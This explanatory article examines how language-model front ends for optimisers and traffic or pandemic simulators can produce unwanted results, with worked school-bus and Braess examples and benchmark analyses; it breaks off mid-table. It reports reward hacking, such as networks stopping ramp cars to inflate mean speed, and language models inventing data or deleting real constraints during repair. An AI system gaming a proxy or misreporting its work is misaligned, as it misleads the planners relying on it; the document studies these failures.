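# Gaps between what people ask for and what language-driven optimisation and simulation tools produce

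## How a plain-language request reaches an optimiser or simulator

An optimiser is software that searches for the decision with the best score on a given objective, within given limits. A simulator is software that computes what would follow from a decision, using a model of something such as traffic, disease or an economy. Transport authorities, hospitals and companies use both for planning. Neither accepts a problem in ordinary words. Somebody has to turn "get the children to school as cheaply as possible" into equations, or "what happens if we close a lane?" into a road map, a list of trips and a file of settings, and this has usually been a specialist's job. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey by Gurobi, the maker of a leading optimiser, in which 81 per cent of its commercial users had advanced degrees.

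Large language models can now do much of the work of turning a request in ordinary words into input for an optimiser or simulator. A language model used this way is called a language front end, and it often reports the result back in words. This is convenient, but the answer can satisfy everything in the encoded problem and still be something nobody wanted. Following a single request from start to finish helps show how this can happen.

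### A school transport request

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a town official types that 240 pupils need a ride to school, that a bus has 60 seats and costs 500 a day, that a van has 12 seats and costs 90, and that the town has 10 drivers. The official asks for the cheapest plan.

The front end writes a formulation, which states the problem mathematically using variables, an objective and constraints. The variables are the quantities the town can decide, here the number of buses, b, and the number of vans, v. The objective is the quantity that the optimiser minimises (or, in other problems, maximises). A constraint is a condition that any acceptable solution must meet.

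| Part of the formulation | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest daily cost | minimise 500b + 90v |
| Constraint | A seat for every pupil | 60b + 12v ≥ 240 |
| Constraint | A driver for every vehicle | b + v ≤ 10 |
| Constraint | No negative or fractional vehicles | b and v are 0, 1, 2, 3, … |

The official did not say that each vehicle makes one trip, that each needs exactly one driver, or that the numbers of buses and vans must be whole. A human analyst would assume these conditions without noticing, and the front end has to add them too. Without the whole-number condition, the best plan would be 2.5 buses and 7.5 vans, at 1,925 a day.

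A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint in the formulation. An optimiser that works on mathematical programs like this one is usually called a solver. Solvers have ways to avoid checking every plan, but here a list is enough. For each number of buses, the table shows the fewest vans that seat everyone. Extra vans or a fifth bus would only add cost.

| Buses | Vans | Drivers needed | Daily cost | Feasible? |
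|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1,800 | No |
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 1,850 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 1,900 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 1,950 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2,000 | Yes |

Vans are cheaper per seat (7.50 against about 8.33), so cost alone would favour an all-van fleet. Replacing five vans with a bus adds 50 to the cost but needs four fewer drivers. The driver limit rules out the three cheapest combinations, so the cheapest feasible fleet is 3 buses and 5 vans, at 1,950.

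In the last stage, the front end reports the result in a sentence such as "the cheapest plan is three buses and five vans, at 1,950 a day". This is correct for the formulation it was given. But "cheapest" means cheapest among the feasible plans, which are those that meet the conditions in the formulation, and the official may have had other conditions in mind.

### From words to equations

OptiMUS, built by AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, handles mixed-integer linear programs like the town's, in which the objective and constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and some variables must be whole numbers. It works in stages, giving a language model a separate instruction at each. The model first picks out the known numbers and lists the objective and every constraint as short sentences in ordinary words. It then turns each sentence into mathematics and labels each variable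 as continuous, integer or yes/no. Next, it writes a few lines of Python for each piece. OptiMUS joins the pieces into one program and runs it, using Gurobi to search for a solution.

If the program crashes, the error message goes back to the language model for repair, up to five times. This loop ends when the code runs, but code that runs can still state the wrong problem (a silent failure). OptiMUS therefore has other checks along the way. One prompts the language model to check whether both sides of a constraint have the same units, which would catch a formula that compares seats with money. Another has the model rate its confidence in its own output from 1 to 5. Anything rated below 4 goes to the user or to a stronger language model.

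By default, the language model makes nearly every modelling choice, including those the request never mentioned. The user supplies the description and can override the model by editing any sentence, formula or line of code in the web application. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues switched user feedback off in their experiments, so their accuracy figures describe the system without human correction. They also assume that the user already knows the problem suits this kind of mathematics and can describe it in enough detail, and they leave helping people with vague problems to future research. That is a large exclusion, because they say a description in ordinary words very rarely determines a single formulation.

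### From words to a simulated city

A traffic simulator needs different input. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a widely used open-source program, follows individual vehicles through a street network. It needs the network, the signal timings, a set of trips with origins, destinations and departure times, and a choice of what to record. SUMO computes what happens but has no objective, so a person or another program has to judge which outcome is better.

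Three front ends from 2025 divide the work in different ways. All three use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024, which gives each tool a machine-readable description of what it does and what input it takes so that a language model can find and call it. Every result below comes from a simulation with a language front end, not from changes to real streets or signals.

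*SUMO-MCP* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes a fairly specific request. In the main test, the prompt specified the road network of Beijing's Chaoyang District, an evening rush hour with a traffic flow of 5,000, a one-hour simulation, and a comparison of four ways to control the signals. The language model looked up the available tools, loaded the ones it needed, downloaded and converted the map, generated trips, ran the four simulations and wrote a comparison. Average delay per vehicle was about 370 seconds with fixed signal timings, 360 with a "green wave" (lights coordinated along a corridor), 268 with signals that respond to arriving traffic, and 179 with Webster's method (cycle lengths and green times calculated from traffic volumes).

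Here the user chose the place, period, volume and comparison, and the language model chose the tools and their order. The model also had some control over the settings, because when a tool returns an error it adjusts the parameters and retries until the step succeeds or time runs out. The choice of trips is less visible. SUMO-MCP can take them from an origin-destination matrix, a table of how many journeys go from each zone to each other zone, or generate them at random. The Chaoyang prompt contained no matrix. Random trips with the right total are valid input, but they may not closely resemble real evening traffic in Beijing.

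Jeong, Chang and Yoon (2025), in *AgentSUMO*, assume that planners and officials will bring goals instead of commands. The language model sorts each request by complexity, compares it with a list of what a simulation needs (area, travel demand, intervention, measures), and proposes values for whatever is missing. For anything beyond a simple task, it also writes a plan, which the user must confirm before it runs.

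In one test, the system was asked how closing one or two lanes of Teheran-ro, a main road in Seoul, for construction would affect congestion. After some clarifying questions, the case became a single lane closed over 500 metres near Gangnam Station between 07:00 and 09:00. The system simulated the same traffic with and without the closure. Mean trip duration rose from 441.66 to 485.00 seconds, roughly 10 per cent, and average speed fell from 9.19 to 9.08 metres per second. Scripts then condensed the simulator's output into a few labelled numbers, which the language model received before writing its summary.

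A vaguer request left more for the model to decide. A traffic officer wanted to know where congestion builds up after an event at Madison Square Garden in New York, and how to clear it faster. The system proposed the initial figures, and the officer could reject any of them. The final scenario had 20,000 spectators, 2,000 cars and nine destinations, with 60 per cent of the cars leaving in the first half hour. In this scenario, the green wave cut average traffic density from 16.5 to 12.9 vehicles per kilometre, while Webster's method cut it to 15.2.

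This ranking is the reverse of the one in Chaoyang. The two results are compatible because the networks, the traffic and the measures all differ. But when a planner asks which signal plan is better, the answer depends on settings she may not have chosen.

*TrafficSimAgent* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the most decisions to language models. It runs on a different simulator, MOSS, and is designed to accept ambiguous instructions. From little more than a district and "morning peak", the models choose how many people travel, where they start and finish, whether they drive or walk, when they leave, how they drive, and their age, gender, education and spending level. The models check their own choices against the presumed intent of the request, but there is no confirmation step like AgentSUMO's.

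To show that this works, Du and colleagues gave the system two loosely worded requests, one for middle-aged, middle-income drivers and one for a mostly female driving population. The populations it generated broadly matched those descriptions. This is some evidence that the model responded to the wording, but little evidence that the simulated drivers resemble the people of any actual district, because the system itself generated all the travel data in the study.

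Newer front ends mostly extend these designs. *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026) describes a planner that splits the request into steps for specialised agents, with one building the network and another producing the demand. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let their system practise on SUMO for about 80 hours and keep what it learned as 150 reusable written procedures. This raised its rate of verified success on test tasks by up to 25 percentage points, but did not help every language model they tried.

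### Objectives, rewards and what gets reported

In the school example the objective is a single line that anyone can read. In the traffic systems it is harder to find.

TrafficSimAgent can improve traffic as well as simulate it, and a language model chooses the method. For an instruction like "minimize average travel time", it may call a conventional algorithm or one that learns by trial and error. For one like "reduce congestion while maintaining safety", it lets language models control the signals and vehicles directly. Systems that learn by trial and error repeat what scores well on a reward function, an objective that the software computes at each step of the simulation. The language models that control TrafficSimAgent's signals also work towards a reward, the type of which is one of the system's settings. This reward combines the difference in pressure between incoming and outgoing lanes,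 the number of queued vehicles and the influence of neighbouring junctions. A person who asked for less congestion therefore gets a controller that works towards this combination of measures.

The mixture is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the desired outcome. Proxies are unavoidable, and many are good. For example, the Madison Square Garden officer wanted congestion to clear faster and got a comparison of average density, which is a reasonable proxy. However, a proxy can improve without any improvement in the desired outcome.

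The choice of measure also matters when the tool reports its results. Du and colleagues' measures include average travel time, which counts only vehicles that finished their trips before the simulation ended. In their test with mostly female drivers, optimisation raised this average from 351.19 to 358.92 seconds, which looks worse, but it also raised the number of completed trips from 1,756 to 1,791. A one-sentence summary could accurately describe the traffic as slower or as better, depending on which figure the front end uses.

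Labelled numbers can also be wrong and still read well. In the heavy-traffic run for Gangnam Station, Jeong and colleagues list a mean trip duration of 415.26 seconds and a mean time loss of 518.58 seconds. They define duration as the time a vehicle takes for its trip, and time loss as the time it loses by driving below its ideal speed. A vehicle cannot lose more time on a trip than the trip took, but the software did not crash, and a fluent summary would have repeated both figures. The two averages may cover different sets of vehicles, or one figure may be a mistake. Jeong and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and they treat the results as confirmation that the simulation behaved as expected.

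### Where the gap can open

The result can differ from what the person wanted because of problems at four points along this path. The front end may write a formulation or simulation settings that describe a different problem from the one in the request. Even if the encoding is faithful, the objective or the reported measure may be a poor proxy for the outcome that matters. An optimiser that works inside a simulator may find a decision that scores well only because the simulator models the world inaccurately. The request may also omit something that would have changed the right answer, such as the longest ride a six-year-old should have to take.

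A single bad plan can involve several of the four. People who study these tools disagree mainly about which one does the most damage and where effort should go.

### Surprising answers and unwanted answers

Users cannot always tell from an answer whether the tool has made a mistake. Suppose a planner asks what a new link road would do, and the answer is that every driver's trip would get longer. The planner would probably suspect a mistake, but there may not be one.

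The effect is called Braess's paradox, after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. Suppose 2,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a town centre each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 25 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. Drivers split evenly, so each narrow stretch carries 1,000 cars and takes 10 minutes, and every trip takes 35 minutes.

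Now the town builds a one-minute link between the midpoints, so that a driver can take both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. Even with all 2,000 cars on it, a narrow stretch takes only 20 minutes, so a narrow stretch plus the link takes 21 minutes, compared with 25 for a wide stretch. Every driver therefore saves time by using the link, whatever the others do. Once they all use it, the trip takes 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 minutes, six minutes longer than before the link was built. No driver can shorten the trip by changing route alone, because either of the old routes would now take 45 minutes.

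Braess's own example also adds a fifth road to a network of four, with travel times that rise in a straight line with the number of cars, as *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (2020) sets out. The paradox also appears in a less simple model. In *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated traffic that changes over time and found that an added path lengthened the average trip. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) reports several real-world observations of the paradox. It may not be rare. *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012) cites a proof by Steinberg and Zangwill that, under reasonable assumptions, the paradox is about as likely to occur as not in general networks. None of this work involved a language front end.

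So surprise alone does not prove an error, and a lack of surprise is little evidence that the answer is right. The school plan of three buses and five vans, at 1,950 a day, looks ordinary, but it fills all 240 seats. If one van fails to start, twelve children have no ride. A town that assumed the plan would include a spare vehicle would not want this answer, yet nothing in the plan's description would prompt anyone to check it.

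A planner can judge a result better by tracing it back to what produced it, and checking whether that holds in the actual town, than by how surprising it is. The link-road result arises because each simulated driver picks their own fastest route. Real drivers more or less do the same, so she has good reason to believe it. She would have much less reason if the result came from randomly generated trips that happened to crowd onto the new link. To tell which of these produced the result, she needs to see the trips and the settings, and a summary in words may well leave both out.

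## The view that the tool encodes the wrong problem

Suppose the front end in the school transport example leaves out the driver limit, b + v ≤ 10. The solver returns 20 vans for 1,800 a day. This plan is 150 cheaper than the correct one and seats every pupil, but it needs 20 drivers and the town has 10. The solver runs without crashing and reports the plan as optimal, because it is optimal for the problem without the driver limit.

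Some researchers think the main obstacle is errors like this, in which the request is reasonable and the optimiser works, but the language model between them states a different problem. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces silent failures to the step where a language model turns words into a mathematical formulation. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) calls correct formulation the central challenge for tools that hand a problem to a solver. If these researchers are right, improving how language models formulate problems should come first.

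An omitted constraint is especially awkward, for a simple mathematical reason. Let F be the set of plans that meet every constraint, and let G be the set of plans that meet all of them except perhaps the driver limit. Every plan in F is also in G, so the cheapest plan in G cannot cost more than the cheapest plan in F:

lowest cost in G ≤ lowest cost in F (here, 1,800 ≤ 1,950)

The same holds for any constraint in any minimisation. Leaving it out either changes nothing or makes the answer look better, so a planner who compares two drafts by cost alone will never have a reason to reject the faulty one.

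### Seven errors that still produce an answer

Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints first among common formulation errors, followed by wrong variable types, misread data and wrong objectives. The table below shows seven errors in the school example, each of which changes only one line of the formulation.

| Error | The faulty line | Solver's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
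| Omitted constraint | b + v ≤ 10 is missing | 20 vans, 1,800 | Ten drivers short |
| Reversed inequality | b + v ≥ 10 | 20 vans, 1,800 | Ten drivers short |
| Maximising instead of minimising | maximise 500b + 90v | 10 buses, 5,000 | The dearest feasible plan, with 360 empty seats |
| Missing cost term | minimise 500b | 3 buses and 5 to 7 vans, 1,500 | Vans count as free, so the plan may include two too many |
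| Two items' data swapped | minimise 90b + 500v | 4 buses, 360 | The real cost is 2,000 |
| Wrong unit | minimise 500b + 450v (van price per five-day week) | 4 buses, 2,000 | The town pays 50 a day more than it needs to |
| Number fixed in the code | 60b + 12v ≥ 240, after enrolment rises to 264 | 3 buses and 5 vans, 1,950 | 24 pupils have no seat |

An official would probably notice a bill of 5,000, or one of 360. The wrong unit is much harder to spot, because the plan works and the stated cost is accurate. The only loss is a saving that nobody knows about. The fixed number is harmless until the enrolment figure changes, so a test on the original data would not reveal it. (With 264 pupils, the right answer would be 3 buses and 7 vans, at 2,130.)

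Whether an error is silent also depends on the rest of the formulation. If the front end maximises cost and also omits the driver limit, the cost can grow without bound. The solver then reports that the problem has no optimum, so the two mistakes together are easier to catch than one alone.

The objective can also apply a cost to the wrong quantity. If a formula multiplies the van price by the number of pupils instead of the number of vans, it adds the same amount to every plan, so the cost does not affect which plan is chosen.

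Larger problems contain less obvious versions of these mistakes. Lian and colleagues describe several from planning the stock of perishable goods, where the formulation tracks how many periods of shelf life each unit has left. In the first period, all stock except the freshest must start at zero:

I(1, k) = 0 for every k below the full shelf life

where I(1, k) is the stock in period 1 with k periods left. Without that line, the solver can assume unlimited free goods already on the shelf, and the total cost falls to about zero. Another error comes from the way Python numbers its lists. The first entry has position 0, so demand in period t is at position t − 1. Language models frequently read position t instead, which shifts the whole demand forecast by one period.

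In a third example, the retailer may substitute premium stock for the basic product, but not the other way round. In pilot experiments with four leading language models, Lian and colleagues found that about 35 per cent of attempts got the direction wrong. A program with this error runs normally and offers premium customers the basic product.

### How often it happens

All the failure rates in this section come from test problems that a language model translated, not from plans that anyone put into practice.

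Lian and colleagues built RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 stock-planning problems, to test cases where many conditions interact. They started with one scenario of three perishable products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. They altered it in 38 ways, such as cutting storage to 30 per cent or adding a minimum order, and made five versions of each with slightly different numbers. The request contains a description of the business, all the data and an instruction to write a program that Gurobi can solve.

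For each of the 38 types, the researchers wrote and solved a reference model, a formulation known to be correct. Under their strict standard, an answer counted as correct if its optimal cost fell within 0.01 per cent of the reference cost. The limit was looser for one group of problems with whole-number orders.

Of the 190 programs DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, 173 (91.1 per cent) ran and returned a feasible solution, but only one (0.5 per cent) was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 produced fewer programs that ran but many more that were correct.

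| Language model and method | Ran with a feasible solution | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct request | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, four-step prompt | 53.2% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, four-step prompt and error feedback | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, direct request | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four-step prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, four-step prompt and error feedback | 99.5% | 31.1% |

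Rounding explains little of this. When Lian and colleagues accepted any cost within 1 per cent of the reference, DeepSeek's direct score rose only to 3.7 per cent and Claude's to 26.8 per cent. They also tested three smaller models, Qwen3-32B, OptMATH-32B and SIRL-32B. On direct requests, these were never correct, but their failures were easy to see because they produced a working program in at most 2.6 per cent of cases.

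The four-step prompt asks the language model to understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and check it against the request. The prompt improved Claude's results on both measures. It made DeepSeek slightly more accurate, but DeepSeek often wrote mathematical notation that it failed to turn into valid code.

These results call for caution, partly because the 190 problems are variations on one retailer and so provide less evidence about optimisation in general than 190 unrelated problems would. Lian and colleagues also list constraint equations among the things they deliberately withheld from the language models, but the sample prompt they print contains the main stock equations and an instruction to implement them exactly. If the other prompts did the same, the language models had more help than the description implies, and their failures are harder to attribute to missing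 information.

The sample prompt also raises the opposite doubt. In the prompt, each distribution centre receives a fixed share of incoming stock, but in the printed reference model each centre orders its own amount. Both versions have the same lowest cost when storage is plentiful, but may not when one warehouse is crowded. If the costs differ, a language model that followed the prompt exactly would be marked wrong.

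This mismatch might matter because every language model scored zero on two groups of problems, one built around scarce resources and the other around extreme conditions. If it recurs in the other prompts, it could explain some of those zeros, but not all of them, since one of the zero-scoring scenarios has practically unlimited storage. It also doesn't explain DeepSeek's score on the 20 core problems. DeepSeek got only one right, while Claude eventually reached 95 per cent, so the prompts and the reference models evidently agree there.

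Scores on other test sets are much higher. Lian and colleagues report that, given direct requests, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the expected answer in 66 per cent of the 100 industrial problems in IndustryOR, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 50 per cent. In *Text2Model*, Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026) tried eight strategies with GPT-5.2, using MiniZinc, a modelling language that works with many solvers. Their best result on IndustryOR was 57 per cent.

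Kadıoğlu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on a collection of 1,318 problems that includes IndustryOR. With one of their two most accurate strategies, 1,271 formulations ran and 956 of those gave the expected answer, so about a quarter of the formulations that ran did not.

Peran and colleagues list a best score of 97.3 per cent on NL4Opt, a set of short, easy word problems. The school example is similarly easy, and a good language model would probably translate it correctly. Errors become common when a problem has dozens of conditions that affect one another, as a real timetable or supply chain does.

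These figures cover language models released up to early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Lian and colleagues also give no score for human specialists working from the same descriptions, so it is unclear how many of the models' many translation errors an experienced analyst would have avoided.

### Why error messages rarely fix it

To correct faulty formulations, OptiMUS sends error messages back to the language model and lets it try again. But the only problems a solver can report are code that fails to run, constraints that contradict each other, and an objective that can improve without limit. A formulation that lacks the driver limit has none of these problems, so the solver returns "optimal" and a cost of 1,800, with no sign that the limit is missing.

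Citing an earlier analysis, Peran and colleagues report that pure coding errors account for only 21 to 31 per cent of failures. Lian and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, even though their feedback was more informative than a typical crash report. When constraints contradicted each other, their system found a minimal conflicting set and named the constraints in it, and the language model could try again up to three times.

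With this feedback, 84 more of DeepSeek's 190 programs ran, but only four more were correct. For Claude, 11 more programs ran, but the number of correct ones stayed at 59. Even with every check in the system switched on, 131 of Claude's 190 programs missed the reference cost, though all of them ran.

Repairing a program can also introduce errors. Lian and colleagues saw language models invent data while trying to fix a program, and had to add a check to block it. A repair could also remove a real condition. If the town had only three drivers, no plan would work, because three buses seat 180 pupils. A language model told that its constraints conflict could clear the error by deleting the driver limit, and the town would receive a plan instead of learning that none was possible.

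Error messages do help where most failures are coding errors. In *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop*, Rossi and Prestwich (2026) asked for formulations in PyOPL, a modelling language too new for language models to be expected to know its rules. Without a grammar description or other help, GPT-5.4-mini got 10 per cent of a difficult test set right, and most of its failures did not compile (the software could not read them as valid PyOPL). Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when messages explained each error and how to fix it, but hardly changed when they gave only the line number.

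Rossi and Prestwich tested a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the same 80 problems, comparing a single attempt with their full system. The full system combines error messages with worked examples and a language model that judges whether the formulation fits the request.

| Outcome with GPT-5.3-Codex | Single attempt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 42 | 63 |
| Did not compile | 28 | 1 |
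| Failed while running | 4 | 5 |
| Ran, but gave a wrong answer | 6 | 11 |

Most of the rescued programs were right, but the number of wrong answers nearly doubled, and users are least likely to notice that kind of failure.

Kadıoğlu and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2 are similarly mixed. On IndustryOR, adding a code-validation step raised the share of runnable formulations from 80 to 86 per cent but left accuracy at 49 per cent. On MAMO-Complex, a set of harder textbook-style problems, the same step raised the runnable share from 57 to 94 per cent and accuracy from 39 to 55 per cent. Repairing the code can therefore help when the formulation was already correct, but it cannot supply a condition that the language model missed in the request.

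### What a matching answer proves

Nearly all of these accuracy figures depend on comparing the optimal value of the generated formulation with the correct value listed in the test set. Researchers would learn more by comparing the formulations line by line, but two correct formulations can use different variables, names and indexing. Rossi and Prestwich explain that matching them automatically is still an open problem in general, and that comparing values is a practical compromise. This method can accept a wrong formulation or reject a correct one.

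First, a wrong formulation can pass a test. Suppose a test version of the school problem gives the town 25 drivers. The cheapest plan is then 20 vans at 1,800, with or without the driver limit, so a front end that always omits the limit is still marked correct. The omission changes the answer only when a town has fewer than 20 drivers.

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, looked for such cases by scoring each part of a formulation separately. One of their measures is constraint recall, the share of the reference model's constraints that also appear in the generated formulation:

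constraint recall = constraints found ÷ (constraints found + constraints missed)

GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B were tested on four problems with six prompts. In the hardest problem, an airport has to schedule landings with the lowest penalties for delay while keeping aircraft a safe interval apart. GPT-5 reached the correct optimal value with all six prompts, but with four of them its constraint recall was only 0.75 because it enforced only part of the separation rules. Presumably the best schedule for this particular set of aircraft kept them far enough apart anyway, though it might not on a busier day.

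In another example, about assigning aircraft to routes, Refai and Ahmed show a formulation that has the correct optimal value but only two of the four required constraints. It included the limits on available aircraft and passenger demand but omitted the capacity limit and the requirement that certain decisions be yes or no.

Four problems are too few to show how often this happens. Constraint recall also penalises every missing constraint equally, even when the omission is harmless. A formulation that omits "no negative quantities" scores lower even if the solver applies that condition by default. The missing separation rules are more serious, and the standard comparison of values did not detect that they were missing.

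RetailOpt-190 is less exposed to this problem, because Lian and colleagues designed many of its cases so that several constraints limit the answer at the same time. Removing one of those constraints would normally change the cost.

Second, a correct formulation can fail because the test set's answer is wrong. Suppose whoever prepared the school problem forgot that vehicles come in whole numbers and recorded 1,925 as the lowest cost. A correct formulation returns 1,950, which is about 1.3 per cent above the recorded answer, so it would fail even with a 1 per cent tolerance.

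Faulty labels seem to be common. Peran and colleagues, again citing earlier work, report errors in 15 to 54 per cent of benchmark annotations, with IndustryOR the worst. Rossi and Prestwich used a collection from which other researchers had removed faulty cases by hand. Its version of IndustryOR has 42 problems instead of 100.

Wrong labels can lower a language model's score as well as raise it, so Peran and colleagues' conclusion that published scores are optimistic upper bounds does not follow. If 54 per cent of IndustryOR's answers were wrong, a perfect translator would match only about 46 per cent of them. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 66 per cent. Either the version that Lian and colleagues used had fewer errors, or Claude sometimes reached the same wrong answer as the person who wrote the label, or it had seen some of the answers in training. It is not possible to tell which from the published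 figures.

An accuracy of 57 or 66 per cent on IndustryOR is therefore a poor guide to how often a language model misstates an industrial problem. The RetailOpt-190 figures are better evidence because the researchers wrote the reference models themselves. However, the mismatch with the sample prompt shows that even this does not guarantee reliable figures.

### What a perfect translation would leave unsolved

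Even if a front end makes none of these mistakes and returns a plan of 3 buses and 5 vans at 1,950 a day, the town may still be unhappy, because the plan has no spare seats and no limit on journey times. The official asked for the cheapest plan and got it, but the town may have cared more about children arriving on time.

None of these is a translation error, and benchmarks like RetailOpt-190 would not count them. Lian and colleagues' descriptions specify all the data, and a reference model fixes the right answer in advance. Somebody has already decided what the retailer wants and how to measure it. This is a sensible way to study translation, and it can show how often a language model misstates a complete request. But because it excludes most other causes of failure, it cannot show what share of unwanted results in real use comes from misstatement.

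Even in these tests, it is not always clear whether a failure comes from a bad translation or an incomplete request. Rossi and Prestwich gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same 15 problems 20 times each. It was right almost every time on most of them, but succeeded in only 60 per cent of attempts on one problem and 70 per cent on another. When they inspected the results, they found that the model was switching between two plausible formulations, for example one that allowed fractions and one that required whole numbers. The wording supported both, so even a better translator could not reliably choose the expected one.

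The evidence also comes almost entirely from mathematical programs. A traffic simulator's input rarely has a single correct version to compare against. If SUMO-MCP used randomly generated trips in its Beijing test, it is hard to say whether that was a wrong translation or a reasonable guess at something the user left out.

Still, dealing with translation first makes practical sense, because nobody can tell whether the objective was well chosen or the request complete until the formulation is right. A town that receives the 20-van plan will find out that it has too few drivers, but not whether the cheapest workable plan was what it wanted.

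## The view that the stated measure is the wrong one

A formulation can match a request line by line and still lead to a bad result, because its objective is a poor proxy for what the person wants. Suppose a planner who wants shorter journeys asks for a higher average speed. The front end encodes average speed as the objective, the optimiser raises it, and a few journeys become endless.

People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Researchers who study systems that learn by trial and error call it reward hacking, when a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the outcome the proxy stands for.

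Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed reward functions by hand and trained small neural networks on them in four simulators. They graded the networks with a second function, the true reward, which expressed what they took the real aim to be. Neither this study nor the later ones that tested remedies on the same tasks used a language front end.

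This strengthens the case in one way, because if an expert writes the measure directly in code and the result is still unwanted, a better translator would not have helped. But Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed measures, so their results cannot show how often planners choose bad ones. For a real example, they cite an analysis of YouTube, where too much emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction, but that system recommends videos and does no planning.

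### Cars that never leave the ramp

The best-known of these tasks takes place in Flow, an extension of the SUMO traffic simulator. Cars on a ramp try to merge onto a straight stretch of motorway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which a car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A neural network controls the rest, setting each car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind. The network learns a policy, or rule for choosing an action in each situation, through trial and error.

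The true aim was short commutes without harsh acceleration. In the proxy, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the mean speed of all the cars. The change seems harmless because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys.

Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so the motorway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars. Mean speed rose because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but mean commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck.

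Some invented numbers show how both can rise together. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and 4 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 24 travel at 20 metres per second, so the mean speed is 20. If the ramp cars stop, the other 20 can travel at 30:

mean speed = (20 × 30 + 4 × 0) ÷ 24 = 25 metres per second

If each car has 1,200 metres to cover, every trip takes 60 seconds with merging. With the ramp blocked, 20 trips take 40 seconds and the other four never end. The mean time across all 24 cars passes 60 seconds once the stopped cars have waited 160 seconds, and it reaches 133 seconds after ten minutes.

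The two measures diverge because a stopped car can only lower the mean speed by a limited amount. Stopping one of the 24 cars when it was doing 30 lowers the mean by 1.25, however long it stands there, while its journey time keeps growing. In this example, a policy could stop seven cars and still produce a higher mean speed than merging would.

Switching to travel time would help only if the measure included the stuck cars. Du and colleagues' average leaves out unfinished trips, so it would give the blocked ramp 40 seconds and the merging traffic 60. An operator would notice the problem at once by watching the ramp, but might miss it in a report that average speed had risen by 25 per cent.

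### Restrictions before the hospitals fill

The pandemic task simulates a population modelled on Austin, Texas. As infection spreads, people move from susceptible to exposed, infected and recovered. Each day the network receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, loosens or keeps the current restrictions, which are set on a five-stage scale.

The proxy balanced public health against the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks trained on it imposed strict rules earlier than smaller ones did. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which scored well on the proxy. But the strict rules came while hospitals were still quiet, and Pan and colleagues argue that restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke unrest. The larger networks did worse on the true reward, which includes political cost.

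Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later ran a version of this task in *Correlated Proxies*. A policy that imitated a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones had a true reward of −12.26, where closer to zero is better. A network trained on the proxy alone scored −29.57.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much political cost matters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) gives political cost a weight of 10 in its version of the task, the same as infections, and gives the level of restrictions a weight of 0.1. The proxy omits political cost, one of the two most heavily weighted terms, so a large drop in the true reward is not surprising. A health official who worried less about unrest might prefer the early lockdown.

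The choice of true reward is even more open in a third task, where a network gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true aim and the patient's health risk as the flawed proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, treating health as the true aim and the cost of insulin as the proxy. Either choice is defensible for some patient. A measure can only be wrong relative to some other aim, and the people in a planning office may not agree on that aim.

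### What happened as the networks grew

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable systems exploit flawed measures more. They varied the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The fourth task was River Raid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
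| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Mean speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
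| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

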